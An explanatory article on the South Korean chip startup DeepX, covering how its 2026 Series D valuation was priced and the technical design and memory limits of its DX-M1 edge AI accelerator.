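# DeepX's $2.2 billion valuation and its AI chips for robots and devices

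## DeepX and the market for AI chips inside devices

DeepX (styled DEEPX) is a South Korean company that designs low-power chips for running AI models inside robots, cameras and factory machines. On 3 August 2026, Bloomberg reported that the company had signed the first part of a new funding round at a valuation of $2.2 billion, about four times its last one, according to The Next Web's *A Korean chip startup just quadrupled to $2.2bn* (2026). The valuation was around 3.14 trillion won, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in Zhitong Finance's *A new AI story in the midst of the stock market downturn* (2026). The round is the company's Series D; startups letter their main funding rounds in order.

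DeepX is not listed on a stock exchange, so its valuation is the price the company and a few investors agree on when the investors put money in. A pre-money valuation excludes the new money, and a post-money valuation includes it. If investors agree that a chain of bakeries is worth $80 million and then put in $20 million, the pre-money valuation is $80 million, the post-money valuation is $100 million, and the new investors own 20 per cent.

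### A chip company without a factory

Lokwon Kim, spelled Kim Nok-won in some papers, founded DeepX in 2018. Accounts of the founding year range from 2016 to 2019, but the most specific, Financial News' *DEEPX's valuation surges about 285-fold from Series A to 2.85 trillion won* (2026), dates the first institutional investment, by the fund Capstone Partners, to June 2018, four months after the company began.

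Kim had wanted to build this kind of chip for some time. As a doctoral student at UCLA, Kim was a visiting scholar at IBM's main research laboratory in 2010 and worked there on a processor for neural networks, a project that IBM had taken on for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Kim later became a lead designer of Apple's A10, A11 and A12 processors, and took the idea for an AI chip to Apple's top executives. They declined, and Kim went back to Korea, as Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *DeepX Founder Aspires to Be ‘Morris Chang of Korea’* (2023) recounts. (Morris Chang founded TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the world's largest contract chipmaker.)

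DeepX has its headquarters in Pangyo, south of Seoul, where many of Korea's chip designers are based. Most of them are fabless, meaning that they design chips but pay a foundry to make them. Kim knew TSMC's production system from Apple but chose Samsung as DeepX's foundry because he wanted the whole Korean chip industry to grow together, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepX, Developer of On-Device and Edge AI Chips*. Fabless companies avoid the cost of a factory but still have to pay for design. DeepX plans to spend more than $100 million developing a next-generation chip with Samsung's technology, according to The Korea Herald's *DeepX bets $100M on new AI chip using Samsung technology* (2026).

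Foundries name each generation of their manufacturing process, called a process node, in nanometres (billionths of a metre). The number once described a real dimension on the chip and is now mostly a label, but a smaller number still means denser transistors that need less power for the same work. DeepX expects about twice the power efficiency from Samsung's 2-nanometre process that it gets from the 5-nanometre one, according to the company release *DEEPX Signs 2nm Process Agreement with Samsung Foundry*, published in Semiconductor Digest.

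DeepX has one main chip at each of those nodes:

- The DX-M1 (5 nanometres) is on sale, mostly for analysing camera images, and has been in mass production since August 2025.
- The DX-M2 (2 nanometres) is a finished design for running language models on about 5 watts. DeepX sent it to Samsung for manufacture in November 2026, a step that engineers call tape-out, and expects the first physical chips in March 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Korean NPU maker DEEPX's new chip wins CES Innovation Award* (2026).

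These chips are designed for inference, which means using an AI model after it has been trained, for example to find the people in a picture. During training, computers adjust the model's millions or billions of internal numbers until its outputs are good enough. Most of the work in inference is multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, repeated many billions of times. An NPU, or neural processing unit, is a chip (or a block within one) whose circuits do that operation and little else. A GPU, the graphics processor on which most AI runs today, handles a much wider range of work and uses more power.

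A drawback of the narrower design is that robot developers, who mostly work with Nvidia's GPUs and software, may have to rewrite working code if they switch to an NPU (권, 2026, *딥엑스 "엔비디아 로봇 SW 호환 시험 통과…인텔·AMD와 협력 확대"*).

Chipmakers usually quote speed in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second. DeepX quotes 25 TOPS for the DX-M1. This is a peak rate, which assumes that data always arrive in time for the next calculation. Data often arrive late, so a chip with a high TOPS figure can spend much of its time waiting for memory.

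### Why run a model inside the device

The industry calls inference inside the device "edge AI" or "on-device AI". The fashionable name is "physical AI" when the device also senses and acts in the physical world, as a robot or a car does. The alternative to on-device inference is to send the data to a data centre, run the model there, and wait for the answer.

Delays in processing camera images matter for a robot such as Hyundai's DAL-e Delivery, which uses DeepX's chip. For illustration, say a delivery robot moves at 1.5 metres a second, a brisk walk, and its camera takes 30 frames a second. A model has to mark the pedestrians, kerbs and doors in every frame. The robot rolls 30 centimetres if the result takes 200 milliseconds, but only 3 centimetres if it takes 20. Using a remote server adds the time needed to send data there and back, which increases when the network is busy.

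Robots have to work in basements and other places with poor reception or no network at all, and a robot that needs a connection to process its camera images must stop when it loses one. Even a good connection can carry only so much video. Uncompressed full high-definition video at 30 frames a second takes about 1.5 gigabits a second. Compression makes the video from one camera manageable, but a city or a factory may have thousands of cameras.

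A home camera that recognises a fall or a stranger by itself can protect privacy, because the pictures need not leave the house. DeepX makes this case for homes and shops on its *DX-M1* product page. The chip alone doesn't guarantee privacy, since the camera's maker can still choose to upload the video.

Running costs also differ, because cloud providers charge for use, while the owner of a chip pays only for electricity after buying it. DEEPX's *The End of Pay-Per Thought AI* puts the saving from a DX-M2 at $315 per device over 36 months. That is a seller's estimate for a chip that Samsung has not yet made, and it depends heavily on how busy the device is. A device that is rarely used, such as a vending machine that answers three questions a day, might never save enough to cover the price of the chip.

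Power matters most in machines that carry their own battery. Each hour, a 5-watt chip uses 1 per cent of a 500-watt-hour battery, and a 70-watt computer uses 14 per cent. Almost all of that power turns into heat, which is hard to remove from a small sealed machine. Kim told Reuters that low-power chips could help keep humanoid robots from overheating (Jin, 2026, *Korean AI chip startup DEEPX, Hyundai work on robots*).

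Most of these arguments come from companies with something to sell. *Enabling Efficient Edge AI Inferencing Through Ecosystem Collaboration* (2026), a white paper from Rambus, which licenses some memory circuitry to DeepX, lists much the same ones. The arguments about connection and privacy hold up reasonably well without a vendor's endorsement, but the one about delay needs closer examination.

### When a server is the better choice

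Robotics researchers have compared the speed of running AI models on the robot and on a remote server, mainly with vision-language-action models (VLAs), large models that take in camera images and an instruction in words and output the robot's movements. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) tested Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a powerful on-board computer for a robot. The Jetson Thor was slower than a server with a consumer graphics card connected over Wi-Fi, and slower than a data-centre GPU even over a 5G connection. Running the model on the robot was faster only when the network was very poor (4G or slower) or the data centre was far away.

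In *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026), a server with a high-end GPU cut the delay by up to a factor of about three, even for a lightweight VLA and with network time included. Battery life can also be a reason to use a server, because on-board inference can shorten it by up to about 45 per cent, according to earlier work cited in the paper. One server can also handle several robots in turn, whereas a robot's own chip sits idle while the robot is parked.

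Robot makers also have to consider how much a delay varies, not just its average. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) gives a navigation model's delay as 196 milliseconds through a remote server and 204 milliseconds on board. The server's times varied more, with occasional spikes, and the report considers the on-board version more robust for following a moving target. A robot near a road has to be safe even at its slowest response, so the steadier on-board version may well be the better choice despite its slightly longer delay.

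These results apply only indirectly to DeepX, because they all involve large models on power-hungry GPUs. A DX-M1 mostly runs object detection, with models far smaller than even a lightweight VLA. On its DEEPX line-up page, the company lists 236 frames a second for one mid-sized detector, or a frame about every 4 milliseconds. If that is right, a server could save almost no time, and the network trip would probably add more time than the faster calculation saved. The 45 per cent figure also does not carry over to a chip that draws 5 watts or less.

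So where a model should run depends a good deal on its size. A data centre is better for models that don't fit in the device, for questions that can wait a second, and for machines that need an answer only now and then. The delivery robot could reasonably use both a data centre and a local chip. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) describes a system in which a large model in the cloud works out the plan from a slightly old image, while a small vision model and controller on the robot combine that plan with the current frame without waiting for the cloud. With this system, the delivery robot could leave the planning for "take this to reception" to the server and avoid the pushchair by itself. It would still need a local chip, but a modest one. With the DX-M2, DeepX is betting that some of the larger model's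 work will also move onto the device.

The future size of this market is uncertain. In April 2026, The Korea Herald reported Kim's forecast that physical AI could more than triple in five years. The Next Web noted that spending on data centres still far exceeds everything else, and that on-device AI pays off at scale only if robots and smart machines become everyday objects. DeepX would also face competition. Dong-Ilbo's *‘피지컬 AI 인프라 기업’ 선언한 딥엑스, 전성비·총소유비용 앞세워 세계 시장 공략* (2026) lists Nvidia, Qualcomm and Arm as the established suppliers, with Mobileye, Ambarella and SiMa.ai in more specialised segments. The better-known Korean startups Rebellions and FuriosaAI are less of a threat because they make chips for data centres.

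### From four chips to the DX-M line

DeepX aimed its first chips at robots and turned to language models later. In 2023, Kim called robotics the sweet spot for the company's chips, meaning delivery robots and factory robots, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance. That year DeepX presented four chips for computer vision, which differed largely in how many cameras each could handle. In DEEPX's *AI chips for all* (2024), Kim reasoned that a security camera and a robot need very different amounts of computing, so a single chip would suit few customers. The table compares the plan, as Edge AI and Vision Alliance reported it, with what followed.

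| Chip | Intended use in 2023 | Speed quoted in 2023 | Planned node | Planned price | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DX-L1 | Devices with one camera | 12 eTOPS | 28 nm | $10 | Became the DX-V1 (5 TOPS); absent from the 2026 line-up |
| DX-L2 | Three or four cameras | 38 eTOPS | 28 nm | $20 | Absent from the 2026 line-up |
| DX-M1 | Ten cameras | 200 eTOPS | 14 nm | $50 | Moved to 5 nm; on sale at 25 TOPS |
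| DX-H1 | Servers for up to 10,000 cameras | 1,600 eTOPS | 5 nm | $1,500 | Now a plug-in card at 100 TOPS |

The eTOPS in the third column is DeepX's own unit. Kim defined one eTOPS as the equivalent of a GPU's TOPS, on the premise that DeepX's chips get more useful work out of each operation. The company equates the DX-M1's 25 TOPS with 200 eTOPS. Other chipmakers do not use the unit, so only the TOPS figure is useful for comparing the DX-M1 with a rival.

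DeepX's first generation shrank from four chips to two during 2024. In May the company was still preparing four for mass production, the most powerful being the 400-TOPS DX-H1, according to SiliconANGLE's *DEEPX raises $80.5M in fresh funding to mass-produce its AI chips* (2024). SamMobile's *DeepX's AI chips to be made using Samsung Foundry's 5nm process* (2024) reported that DeepX signed a mass-production contract for the DX-M1 in August, after making prototypes on all three nodes. By the end of that month, *DeepX Hints At Next-Gen AI Chips* (Ward-Foxton, 2024) described two first-generation chips, the DX-M1 and the small DX-V1 for cameras. DEEPX's list of modules now uses the DX-H1 name for a "Quattro" card that delivers 100 TOPS on 20 watts, exactly what four DX-M1s would add up to.

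The most likely reason is cost. A camera chip such as the DX-V1 has to include a general processor, an image processor and a video codec, all suited to one kind of product. The DX-M1 is an accelerator that works alongside the customer's existing main processor, and the same part can go into a robot, an industrial PC or a server. For a small company, one design with many uses is far cheaper to bring to production than four. DeepX is still pursuing camera chips and lists a newer one, the DX-V3, as "coming soon".

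DeepX has focused less on cars. In 2023, Kim argued that selling chips to carmakers was a losing proposition for a startup because testing and approval take so long, and preferred to license the design to them. In 2025, Tim Park, the company's strategic marketing director, told Flaherty in *DeepX plans 2nm edge AI chip* that DeepX was not really targeting cars directly at that stage, and instead named humanoid robots as a market for the DX-M2.

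DeepX's launch dates have tended to slip. In March 2024 it expected the DX-M1 to reach the market late that year. In 2025 it was aiming for mass production in the first half of the year, but production began in August. In April 2026, Dong-A Ilbo reported a 2028 target for the third-generation chip, the DX-M3. By late November the date was 2029 or later, 권 reported.

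## How the Series D round was priced and paid in

DeepX has to pay for its next chips years before they bring in any money. In April 2026, ZDNet Korea's *딥엑스, 레고형 AI 풀스택 공개…"韓 피지컬 AI 수출국 만들 것* reported that the company was raising a new round to develop them. Kim told Reuters that DeepX was talking to the government and investors about raising more than 600 billion won (then $408 million). The executives would not disclose the round's valuation. They expected to close the round in the first half of the year, according to S&P Global's *DeepX considers public listing in South Korea, secondary listing in US*.

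The round took longer than planned. At the start of August, DeepX signed a deal for 42 billion won (about $29 million) with two existing shareholders, BNW Investment and DS Asset Management. That was 7 per cent of the sum Kim had named in April. Companies often raise large rounds in parts like this, called tranches or closings. They take money from the investors who are ready and keep negotiating with the rest, normally at the same price per share.

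DeepX was also in talks to raise up to another 300 billion won by September, or $209 million in The Next Web's conversion. People familiar with the matter said the company hoped for a valuation of up to 3.5 trillion won once the round was complete. Zhitong Finance and IT之家's *消息称韩国芯片独角兽DeepX估值飙升4倍至3.14万亿韩元* (2026), which relayed Bloomberg's story in Chinese, describe the 3.5 trillion won as post-money. Neither says whether the 3.14 trillion won in the headlines was pre- or post-money.

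By 1 September the sum secured had grown to more than 300 billion won, Financial News reported, and DeepX planned to reach about 600 billion by the end of the year through further closings. The target was roughly the same as in April, but the deadline was six months later. The newspaper says that private equity funds, financial holding companies, securities firms, venture capital firms and strategic investors took part, but it doesn't name them or say how many were new to the company.

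"Secured" could mean that DeepX had received the money or only that investors had signed agreements to invest it. No other closing seems to have been publicly reported by early December 2026, so it is unclear whether DeepX has received the second 300 billion won.

### Two valuations four weeks apart

Financial News gave the pre-money valuation as 2.85 trillion won, below the 3.14 trillion reported in early August. The two figures more likely describe the same price at different stages of the round than a price cut by DeepX. Adding 300 billion won of new money to 2.85 trillion gives 3.15 trillion, almost exactly the August figure, and adding 600 billion gives 3.45 trillion, close to the hoped-for 3.5 trillion.

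If that is right, the headline valuation of $2.2 billion was post-money and included money DeepX did not yet have. With only the first 42 billion won added, the company was worth 2.89 trillion won, or about $2.0 billion at the August exchange rate. The remaining 250 billion won or so (about $170 million) was still under negotiation.

This is an inference from the arithmetic, and another reading also fits some of the numbers. If 3.14 trillion was the pre-money valuation, adding the 42 billion and then the 300 billion under discussion gives 3.48 trillion, which also rounds to 3.5 trillion. The Next Web's account fits this reading better because it ties the higher valuation to the $209 million alone. But this reading would mean that DeepX sold shares in September for about 9 per cent less than BNW and DS had paid in August, unless Financial News counted the shares differently, for example by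 leaving out employees' stock options. The first reading is simpler and probably correct. The price per share would show which is right, but none of these reports gives it.

The pre-money valuation of 2.85 trillion won is the better measure of what investors thought the business was worth, because the post-money figure also includes their own investment. Startups routinely quote post-money valuations, and there is nothing improper about doing so. Most of the outstanding money seems to have been paid in within a month.

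The effect of the closings is easier to follow with shares. Suppose that DeepX had 28.5 million shares before the round, which makes each one cost 100,000 won. (The share count is invented, but the percentages don't depend on it.)

| Stage | New money so far | Total shares | Post-money valuation | Owned by first-tranche buyers | Owned by all Series D buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the round | none | 28.5 million | 2.85 trillion won | – | – |
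| First tranche | 42 billion won | 28.92 million | 2.89 trillion won | 1.45% | 1.45% |
| At 300 billion won | 300 billion won | 31.5 million | 3.15 trillion won | 1.33% | 9.5% |
| At 600 billion won | 600 billion won | 34.5 million | 3.45 trillion won | 1.22% | 17.4% |

BNW and DS bought 420,000 of these imaginary shares, or about 1.3 per cent of the company at the headline valuation. Their percentage falls as other investors join, but the value of their stake does not, because each new share brings in 100,000 won of cash. Until the September money came in, the $2.2 billion valuation was based on the sale of that 1.3 per cent.

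### The price of earlier rounds

DeepX's valuation has risen at every round. The figures for 2019 and 2021 come from Financial News, which does not label them pre-money or post-money.

| Round | Date | Valuation | Investors named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | 2019 | About 10 billion won | Capstone Partners |
| Series B | 2021 | 80–100 billion won | Korea Development Bank, Hyundai Motor, DS Asset Management, Timefolio, Shinhan Capital |
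| Series C | May 2024 | 723 billion won, pre-money | SkyLake Equity Partners (lead), BNW Investment, AJU IB, Timefolio |
| Series D | From August 2026 | 2.85 trillion won, pre-money | BNW Investment, DS Asset Management, others unnamed |

DEEPX's press release (2024) at first gave the Series C valuation only as a multiple, more than eight times that of the previous round, and SiliconANGLE noted that the company had disclosed no absolute numbers. Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker DeepX's Valuation Vaults Up in SkyLake-Led Funding* (2024) cited the company's figure of "more than 700 billion won." DatacenterDynamics' *AI chip startup Deepx raises $80m, receives $529m valuation* gave it as $529 million, and the investment database Kando lists a pre-money valuation of 723 billion won. These accounts agree. If 723 billion won was more than eight times the Series B valuation, the Series B valuation was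 below about 90 billion won, which is within the range that Financial News gives.

How far the price has risen since 2024 depends on what one compares:

- **Pre-money with pre-money:** 2.85 trillion won is 3.9 times 723 billion. In dollars the rise is about 3.75 times, because the won weakened from roughly 1,367 to the dollar to roughly 1,435.
- **The August headline with the 2024 figure:** 3.14 trillion won is 4.3 times 723 billion, and $2.2 billion is 4.2 times $529 million. This probably sets a post-money figure against a pre-money one, which flatters the result.
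- **The gain on a Series C share:** about 3.4 times. Series C investors put in 108.5 billion won, by Kando's count, so the company was worth about 831 billion won once they had paid, and that is the price at which they bought.

"About four times" is therefore a fair summary of the company's growth in value, but it overstates what the last round's investors have earned on paper. (If Kando's label is wrong and the 723 billion was post-money, their gain is 3.9 times.)

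The same correction applies to the 285-fold rise since Series A in Financial News' headline. That is the rise in the value of the whole company, which has issued many new shares since then. Series C alone cut the earlier owners' stake by 13 per cent. A share bought in 2019 can therefore have risen at most about 250-fold, and less once Series B is included. That is still a very large return if the owner can sell at that price.

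DeepX's valuation has grown by a smaller multiple with each round: eight to ten times from Series A to B, a little over eight times from B to C, and about four times from C to D. In won, the latest increase is by far the largest, at more than 2 trillion. Series D is also the first round since DeepX began selling chips in volume. DatacenterDynamics reported that the company had about 65 employees and no customers at the time of Series C.

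A full 600 billion won would be about four times everything DeepX had raised before 2026. This holds whether the company had raised $25 million from 11 investors before Series C, as Joshi reports in *Deepx's AI Chip Targets Cameras*, or $15 million, as Kando's running total implies.

### Who set the price

The first two buyers, DS Asset Management and BNW, had owned DeepX shares since Series B and Series C respectively. Existing owners have a reason to like a high price, because funds often value their unlisted shares at the price of the latest round. A fund that held 1 per cent of DeepX after Series C had a stake worth 8.3 billion won in 2024. At the Series D price, that stake is worth 28.5 billion won, a paper gain of about 20 billion. A small purchase at a high price can therefore add more to the value a fund reports to its investors than the purchase costs. For that reason, analysts usually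 give more weight to a round led by a new investor.

Existing investors also know more than newcomers, because they have had years to watch whether the company meets its deadlines and they usually see its accounts. BNW's chairman, Kim Jea-wook, once ran Samsung's memory business and is better placed than most fund managers to judge a chip startup. The 42 billion won is also at risk. If the price is too high, BNW and DS will lose money on the new shares, whatever the reported value of their old ones.

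SkyLake, which led Series C and became DeepX's second-largest shareholder, was not among the buyers named in August. Its absence is not very informative, because SkyLake may have joined in September, and private equity funds often have limits on how much they can invest in one company.

The September money is better evidence than the August money, because there was much more of it and it came from a wider group. How much better depends on how many of those investors were new and what they received besides shares. A strategic investor, meaning a company with a business reason to own the shares, might accept a higher price than a pension fund would, in return for early access to chips or a closer partnership.

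Financial News reported that DeepX and its main investors each picked independent appraisers, and that the valuation also drew on several of their assessments. Having appraisers on both sides makes it harder for either side to dictate the number, though it is still an estimate. An appraiser can value a mature company from its profits, but DeepX had sales of only about 3.3 billion won in 2025, so almost all of its value lies in what it might sell later.

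The usual method for such a company is to forecast its value in some future year, then discount that value for the wait and the risk. If an appraiser expects DeepX to be worth 10 trillion won in five years, it is worth 3.3 trillion today at a discount rate of 25 per cent a year, 2.7 trillion at 30 per cent and 1.9 trillion at 40 per cent. All three rates are defensible for a young chip company, and the 10 trillion forecast is itself a guess, probably based on the company's own sales plan. Financial News does not report the appraisers' methods or forecasts, or how far apart their valuations were. Even close agreement would not show that the valuations were right if the appraisers all started from the same sales plan.

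Professional investors, some of whom had known the company for years, were willing to pay this price for a small part of it, but that doesn't mean anyone would pay 2.85 trillion won for the whole.

### Preferred shares and the headline figure

A headline valuation multiplies the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares, even though a startup's shares are seldom all alike. Founders and employees mostly hold ordinary shares, while venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which carry extra rights. The most common is a liquidation preference, which lets holders take their money back before ordinary shareholders get anything if the company is sold or wound up. If the sale price is high enough that a percentage of the proceeds would be worth more, they will convert to ordinary shares instead.

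The imaginary shares can show how this affects a valuation. If the round reaches 600 billion won, the new investors hold 6 million preferred shares and everyone else holds 28.5 million ordinary ones. (In reality, the earlier investors probably have preferences of their own.) The headline valuation is then 3.45 trillion won.

Suppose a buyer takes the company for 1 trillion won. If the new investors held ordinary shares, they would get 17.4 per cent, or 174 billion won. With the preference, they get back their full 600 billion, and the other owners share the remaining 400 billion. That works out to 100,000 won per preferred share and about 14,000 per ordinary share. If the company sells for 5 trillion won instead, the new investors convert to ordinary shares, and every share pays about 145,000 won. The preference makes a difference in any sale below the headline valuation of 3.45 trillion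 won.

If the two outcomes are equally likely, a preferred share pays 122,500 won on average and an ordinary share 79,500, so an ordinary share is worth about 65 per cent as much. If 100,000 won is a fair price today for a preferred share, an ordinary share is worth about 65,000 won, and the whole company is worth 2.45 trillion won rather than 3.45 trillion. The headline valuation is then about 40 per cent too high, even though nobody has lied and the new investors have paid a fair price.

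The odds in that example are invented, but the effect is well documented in the United States. *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020), by the finance researchers Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev, used share terms from legal filings to value each class of share separately at 135 American companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. The reported valuations were on average 48 per cent above the paper's estimates of fair value. For ordinary shares alone, the gap was 56 per cent. By the paper's estimates, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

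Some of those companies had given their latest investors more than a simple preference. In 30 per cent of them, the newest investors ranked ahead of all other investors. In 24 per cent they could block a stock market listing at a low price, and in 15 per cent they had a guaranteed return if the company listed, normally in the form of extra shares. Terms like these let a company announce a higher valuation in exchange for treating its other shareholders worse, which may appeal to a founder who wants a large number to announce.

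If the average American gap applied to DeepX, its 3.14 trillion won valuation would fall to about 2.1 trillion. But there is no particular reason to think DeepX is average, and Korean contracts differ from American ones. Venture investors in Korea commonly buy redeemable convertible preferred shares, which they can convert into ordinary shares. They can also return the shares for cash, but only if the company has enough profit to pay out, so this right is worth little at a company without such profits. The conversion terms matter more, because some contracts give the investor extra ordinary shares if a later round or a listing is priced lower.

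Neither Financial News nor the outlets that relayed Bloomberg's report give the class of share that Series D investors bought or any of its terms. Some of that information may be on file, since Korean companies above a certain size must publish audited accounts, whose notes often describe preferred shares. Accounts for 2026 would not appear until 2027.

The value of the terms depends partly on whether DeepX lists on the stock market, as it plans to, and at what price. Preferred shares normally convert into ordinary shares at a listing, which ends a plain liquidation preference. The distinction between the classes will hardly matter if DeepX lists above the Series D price, but it will matter a good deal if DeepX lists below that price or doesn't list at all, because the employees and founders who hold ordinary shares would then bear most of the shortfall.

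## How the DX-M1 runs a neural network

The DX-M1 is the main chip DeepX sells today. Customers usually buy it on a 22 by 80 millimetre circuit board that plugs into an M.2 slot, the kind laptops use for storage drives. This module works alongside a host computer, such as a Raspberry Pi or an industrial PC, which reads the camera, sends pictures to the module and acts on the results.

### One frame from camera to result

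Suppose that the delivery robot has a full high-definition camera and looks for pedestrians with YOLOv8s, a small model from a popular family of object detectors by the software company Ultralytics. The steps below follow the account in DEEPX's *Model Inference*, a guide for programmers:

1. The host shrinks the picture to the size the model expects, 640 by 640 pixels, and fills the leftover space with grey. With one byte each for red, green and blue, the result is about 1.2 megabytes.
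2. If necessary, the host rearranges the bytes into the order that suits the chip and adds padding.
3. The host sends the picture to the module over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard link between a computer and its plug-in cards. This takes about 0.3 milliseconds at the module's full 4 gigabytes a second, or 1.2 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 5, which has one PCIe lane instead of four.
4. An NPU core on the chip runs the model layer by layer. Each layer takes in a grid of numbers and puts out another.
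5. The results go back to the host. A detector like this one produces 8,400 candidate boxes, each with four coordinates and 80 scores, one for every kind of object it knows.
6. The host runs any parts of the model that the NPU can't, throws away weak and duplicate boxes, and passes the rest to the robot's software.

Nearly all the arithmetic happens in the fourth step. Thousands of multiply-accumulate units (MACs) in an NPU core multiply each layer's inputs by its weights (the numbers that training adjusted) and add up the results. Each finished total becomes an input to the next layer. The weights are stored outside the chip in the module's LPDDR5, a low-power memory common in phones. As in other NPUs, a much smaller memory on the chip holds the numbers currently in use.

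The steps overlap, so the host can prepare one frame while the NPU works on others. Radxa's *DX-RT runtime* describes a test on a small computer made by Radxa, which also sells the module. The test used ResNet-50, a model that names the main object in a picture. One frame took 2.9 milliseconds to compute and 6.4 milliseconds from request to result. The module still processed 915 frames a second, because about six were in progress at any time (915 × 0.0064 is 5.9). DeepX's software also sets aside six buffers by default.

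For a robot that has to brake for a pushchair, the delay matters more than the number of frames a second. The delay can be long on a slow set-up. In a demonstration on a Raspberry Pi 5, the hardware maker Sixfab recorded a delay of 400 milliseconds in the inference step at 16 frames a second, again with about six frames in progress. The delivery robot would roll 60 centimetres in that time. Fewer buffers would probably shorten the delay, since each frame would spend less time in the queue.

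### The published specification

The DX-M1 draws 1 to 5 watts, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Monthly Orders Surpass Annual Sales* (2026). DEEPX gives more detail in two brochures, *DX-M1 Chip for Every AIoT* (2025) on the chip and *DX-M1 M.2 LPDDR5x2 for Every AIoT* (2025) on the module.

| Feature | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | Samsung, 5 nm | The Asia Business Daily |
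| Peak speed | 25 TOPS with 8-bit whole numbers | DeepX |
| Power | Typically 3 W, at most 5 W | DeepX |
| NPU cores | 3, running at 1 GHz | DeepX for the number, Radxa for the clock |
| External memory | 4 GB of LPDDR5 | DeepX |
| Memory bandwidth | 51.2 GB/s at most; 44.8 GB/s on Radxa's module | Calculated from the memory's width and data rate |
| Link to the host | PCIe, 4 GB/s | DeepX |
| Size of on-chip memory | Not in the brochures | – |
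| Number and layout of MACs | Not in the brochures | – |

The memory has four 16-bit channels, or 64 data lines. Each line carries 6.4 billion bits a second, which gives a total bandwidth of about 410 billion bits, or 51.2 gigabytes, a second. The reported data rate for Radxa's module was slightly lower.

The number of MACs can also be estimated. Each one does two operations per clock cycle, a multiplication and an addition, so at 1 GHz the chip needs about 12,500 of them to reach 25 TOPS, or roughly 4,200 in each core. A 64-by-64 grid of MACs in each core would give 24.6 TOPS, which rounds to 25. DeepX's software also pads much of its data to multiples of 64, so this layout is a reasonable guess.

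The missing figure for on-chip memory is a bigger obstacle to judging the design from outside, because the size of that memory largely determines how often the chip must access external memory.

Buyers could confuse the DX-M1 with the DX-M1M, a smaller module. DEEPX's *DX-M1M M.2 Module* (2026) lists the same rated speed of 25 TOPS, but the DX-M1M has only 2 gigabytes of an older type of memory (LPDDR4X) and half as many PCIe lanes. It could therefore be slower on some models.

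### Why moving data can cost more than arithmetic

A circuit has to charge a wire to send a bit along it, and longer wires take more energy to charge. The wires inside a MAC are a few thousandths of a millimetre long. The path to external memory runs across the chip, out through its package and over the circuit board, and the memory chip has to open a whole row of cells before it can read one number.

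DeepX's own figures allow a rough comparison between the energy used for arithmetic and the energy used to fetch data from memory. Its *DX Model Zoo*, a catalogue of 271 converted models, reports 134 frames of YOLOv8s per joule of energy used by the chip. One frame takes 28.6 billion operations, a figure that MediaTek's *YOLOv8s Models* credits to Ultralytics. That is 14.3 billion multiply-adds, so the chip uses about 0.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per multiply-add, including the energy for everything else it does. Fetching one bit from phone-type memory takes a few picojoules. Assuming 5 picojoules per bit for illustration, fetching a byte takes 40 picojoules, as much as about 80 multiply-adds.

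If the chip fetched both the input and the weight from external memory for every multiply-add, each frame would need 28.6 gigabytes of data. The memory could supply data for fewer than two frames a second, and the fetching alone would use more than a joule per frame, about 150 times what the chip uses in DeepX's test.

Image models can avoid almost all of this. Their main operation is convolution, in which a small filter, typically a grid of 3 by 3 weights for each input channel, slides across the picture and produces one output at every position. If a layer has 80 by 80 positions, it uses each weight 6,400 times. The chip can fetch a weight once, keep it next to the MACs and use it at every position before fetching the next. Inputs are reusable too, because neighbouring positions overlap and every filter in the layer is applied to the same picture. YOLOv8s has 11.2 million weights, and each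 is used in about 1,280 multiply-adds per frame on average. Reading every weight once takes less than half a millijoule, again assuming 40 picojoules a byte.

In practice the saving is smaller because the chip must also store the results between layers. An early layer of YOLOv8s outputs 32 numbers for each of 320 by 320 positions, or 3.3 megabytes. If that doesn't fit in the on-chip memory, the chip has to either write it to off-chip memory and read it back or process the image in strips.

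Cutting this traffic is supposed to be one of DeepX's main strengths. On its technology page, DeepX claims its chips use external memory far less than GPUs and rival NPUs, which would also let customers buy fewer memory chips. The page gives no figures, and the power comparison next to the claim comes from chip-design software, not measurements on a finished chip. The claim is plausible, since any good NPU limits memory traffic, but there is little public evidence on whether DeepX does this better than its competitors.

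DeepX considered graphics memory and HBM, the stacked memory in data-centre GPUs, before choosing LPDDR5, according to Rambus' *Empowering Next-Gen AI with High-Performance Memory Solutions*. Rambus argues that graphics memory uses too much power, that HBM costs too much and complicates packaging, and that on-chip memory is fast but too expensive in large amounts. Rambus has an interest in that conclusion because it supplies DeepX, but most makers of low-power devices have made the same choice as DeepX.

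### A ceiling of about 870 frames a second

At its peak rate of 25 trillion operations a second, the DX-M1 could run YOLOv8s, which needs 28.6 billion operations a frame, on at most 874 frames a second. DeepX's catalogue lists 366 frames a second, or 42 per cent of that limit, for a module in a fast desktop PC.

Some of the gap comes from idle MACs. A colour picture has three channels, so hardware that handles 64 channels at a time would be mostly idle in the first layer unless the software rearranges the work. Layers also contain steps other than multiply-adds, such as resizing a grid or picking the largest of several numbers, and the usual operation counts mostly omit them.

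Memory can be a much tighter limit for other models. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, needs so little arithmetic that its ceiling would be about 17,000 frames a second, but DeepX reports 634. The likely reason is that AlexNet has 61 million weights and uses most of them only once per picture. Reading 61 megabytes 634 times a second takes 38.7 gigabytes a second. VGG11, a classifier with ten times as much arithmetic and 133 million weights, runs at 287 frames a second, which works out to 38.1 gigabytes a second. Two such different models would hardly need the same memory traffic by chance. The chip seems to run into its memory limit at around 38 gigabytes a second, not far below the theoretical maximum. (Language models also use most weights once per word, so this limit matters a great deal for the DX-M2.)

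YOLOv8s has only 11 megabytes of weights, well below that limit. Its speed depends more on the host. On an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a single-board computer, DeepX got 84 frames a second. Faster routines for the parts of the model that run on the host's processor raised this to 128, and rearranging the data faster added only three more. So a customer who puts the DX-M1 in a cheap device may get about a third of the catalogue speed, with the NPU idle much of the time.

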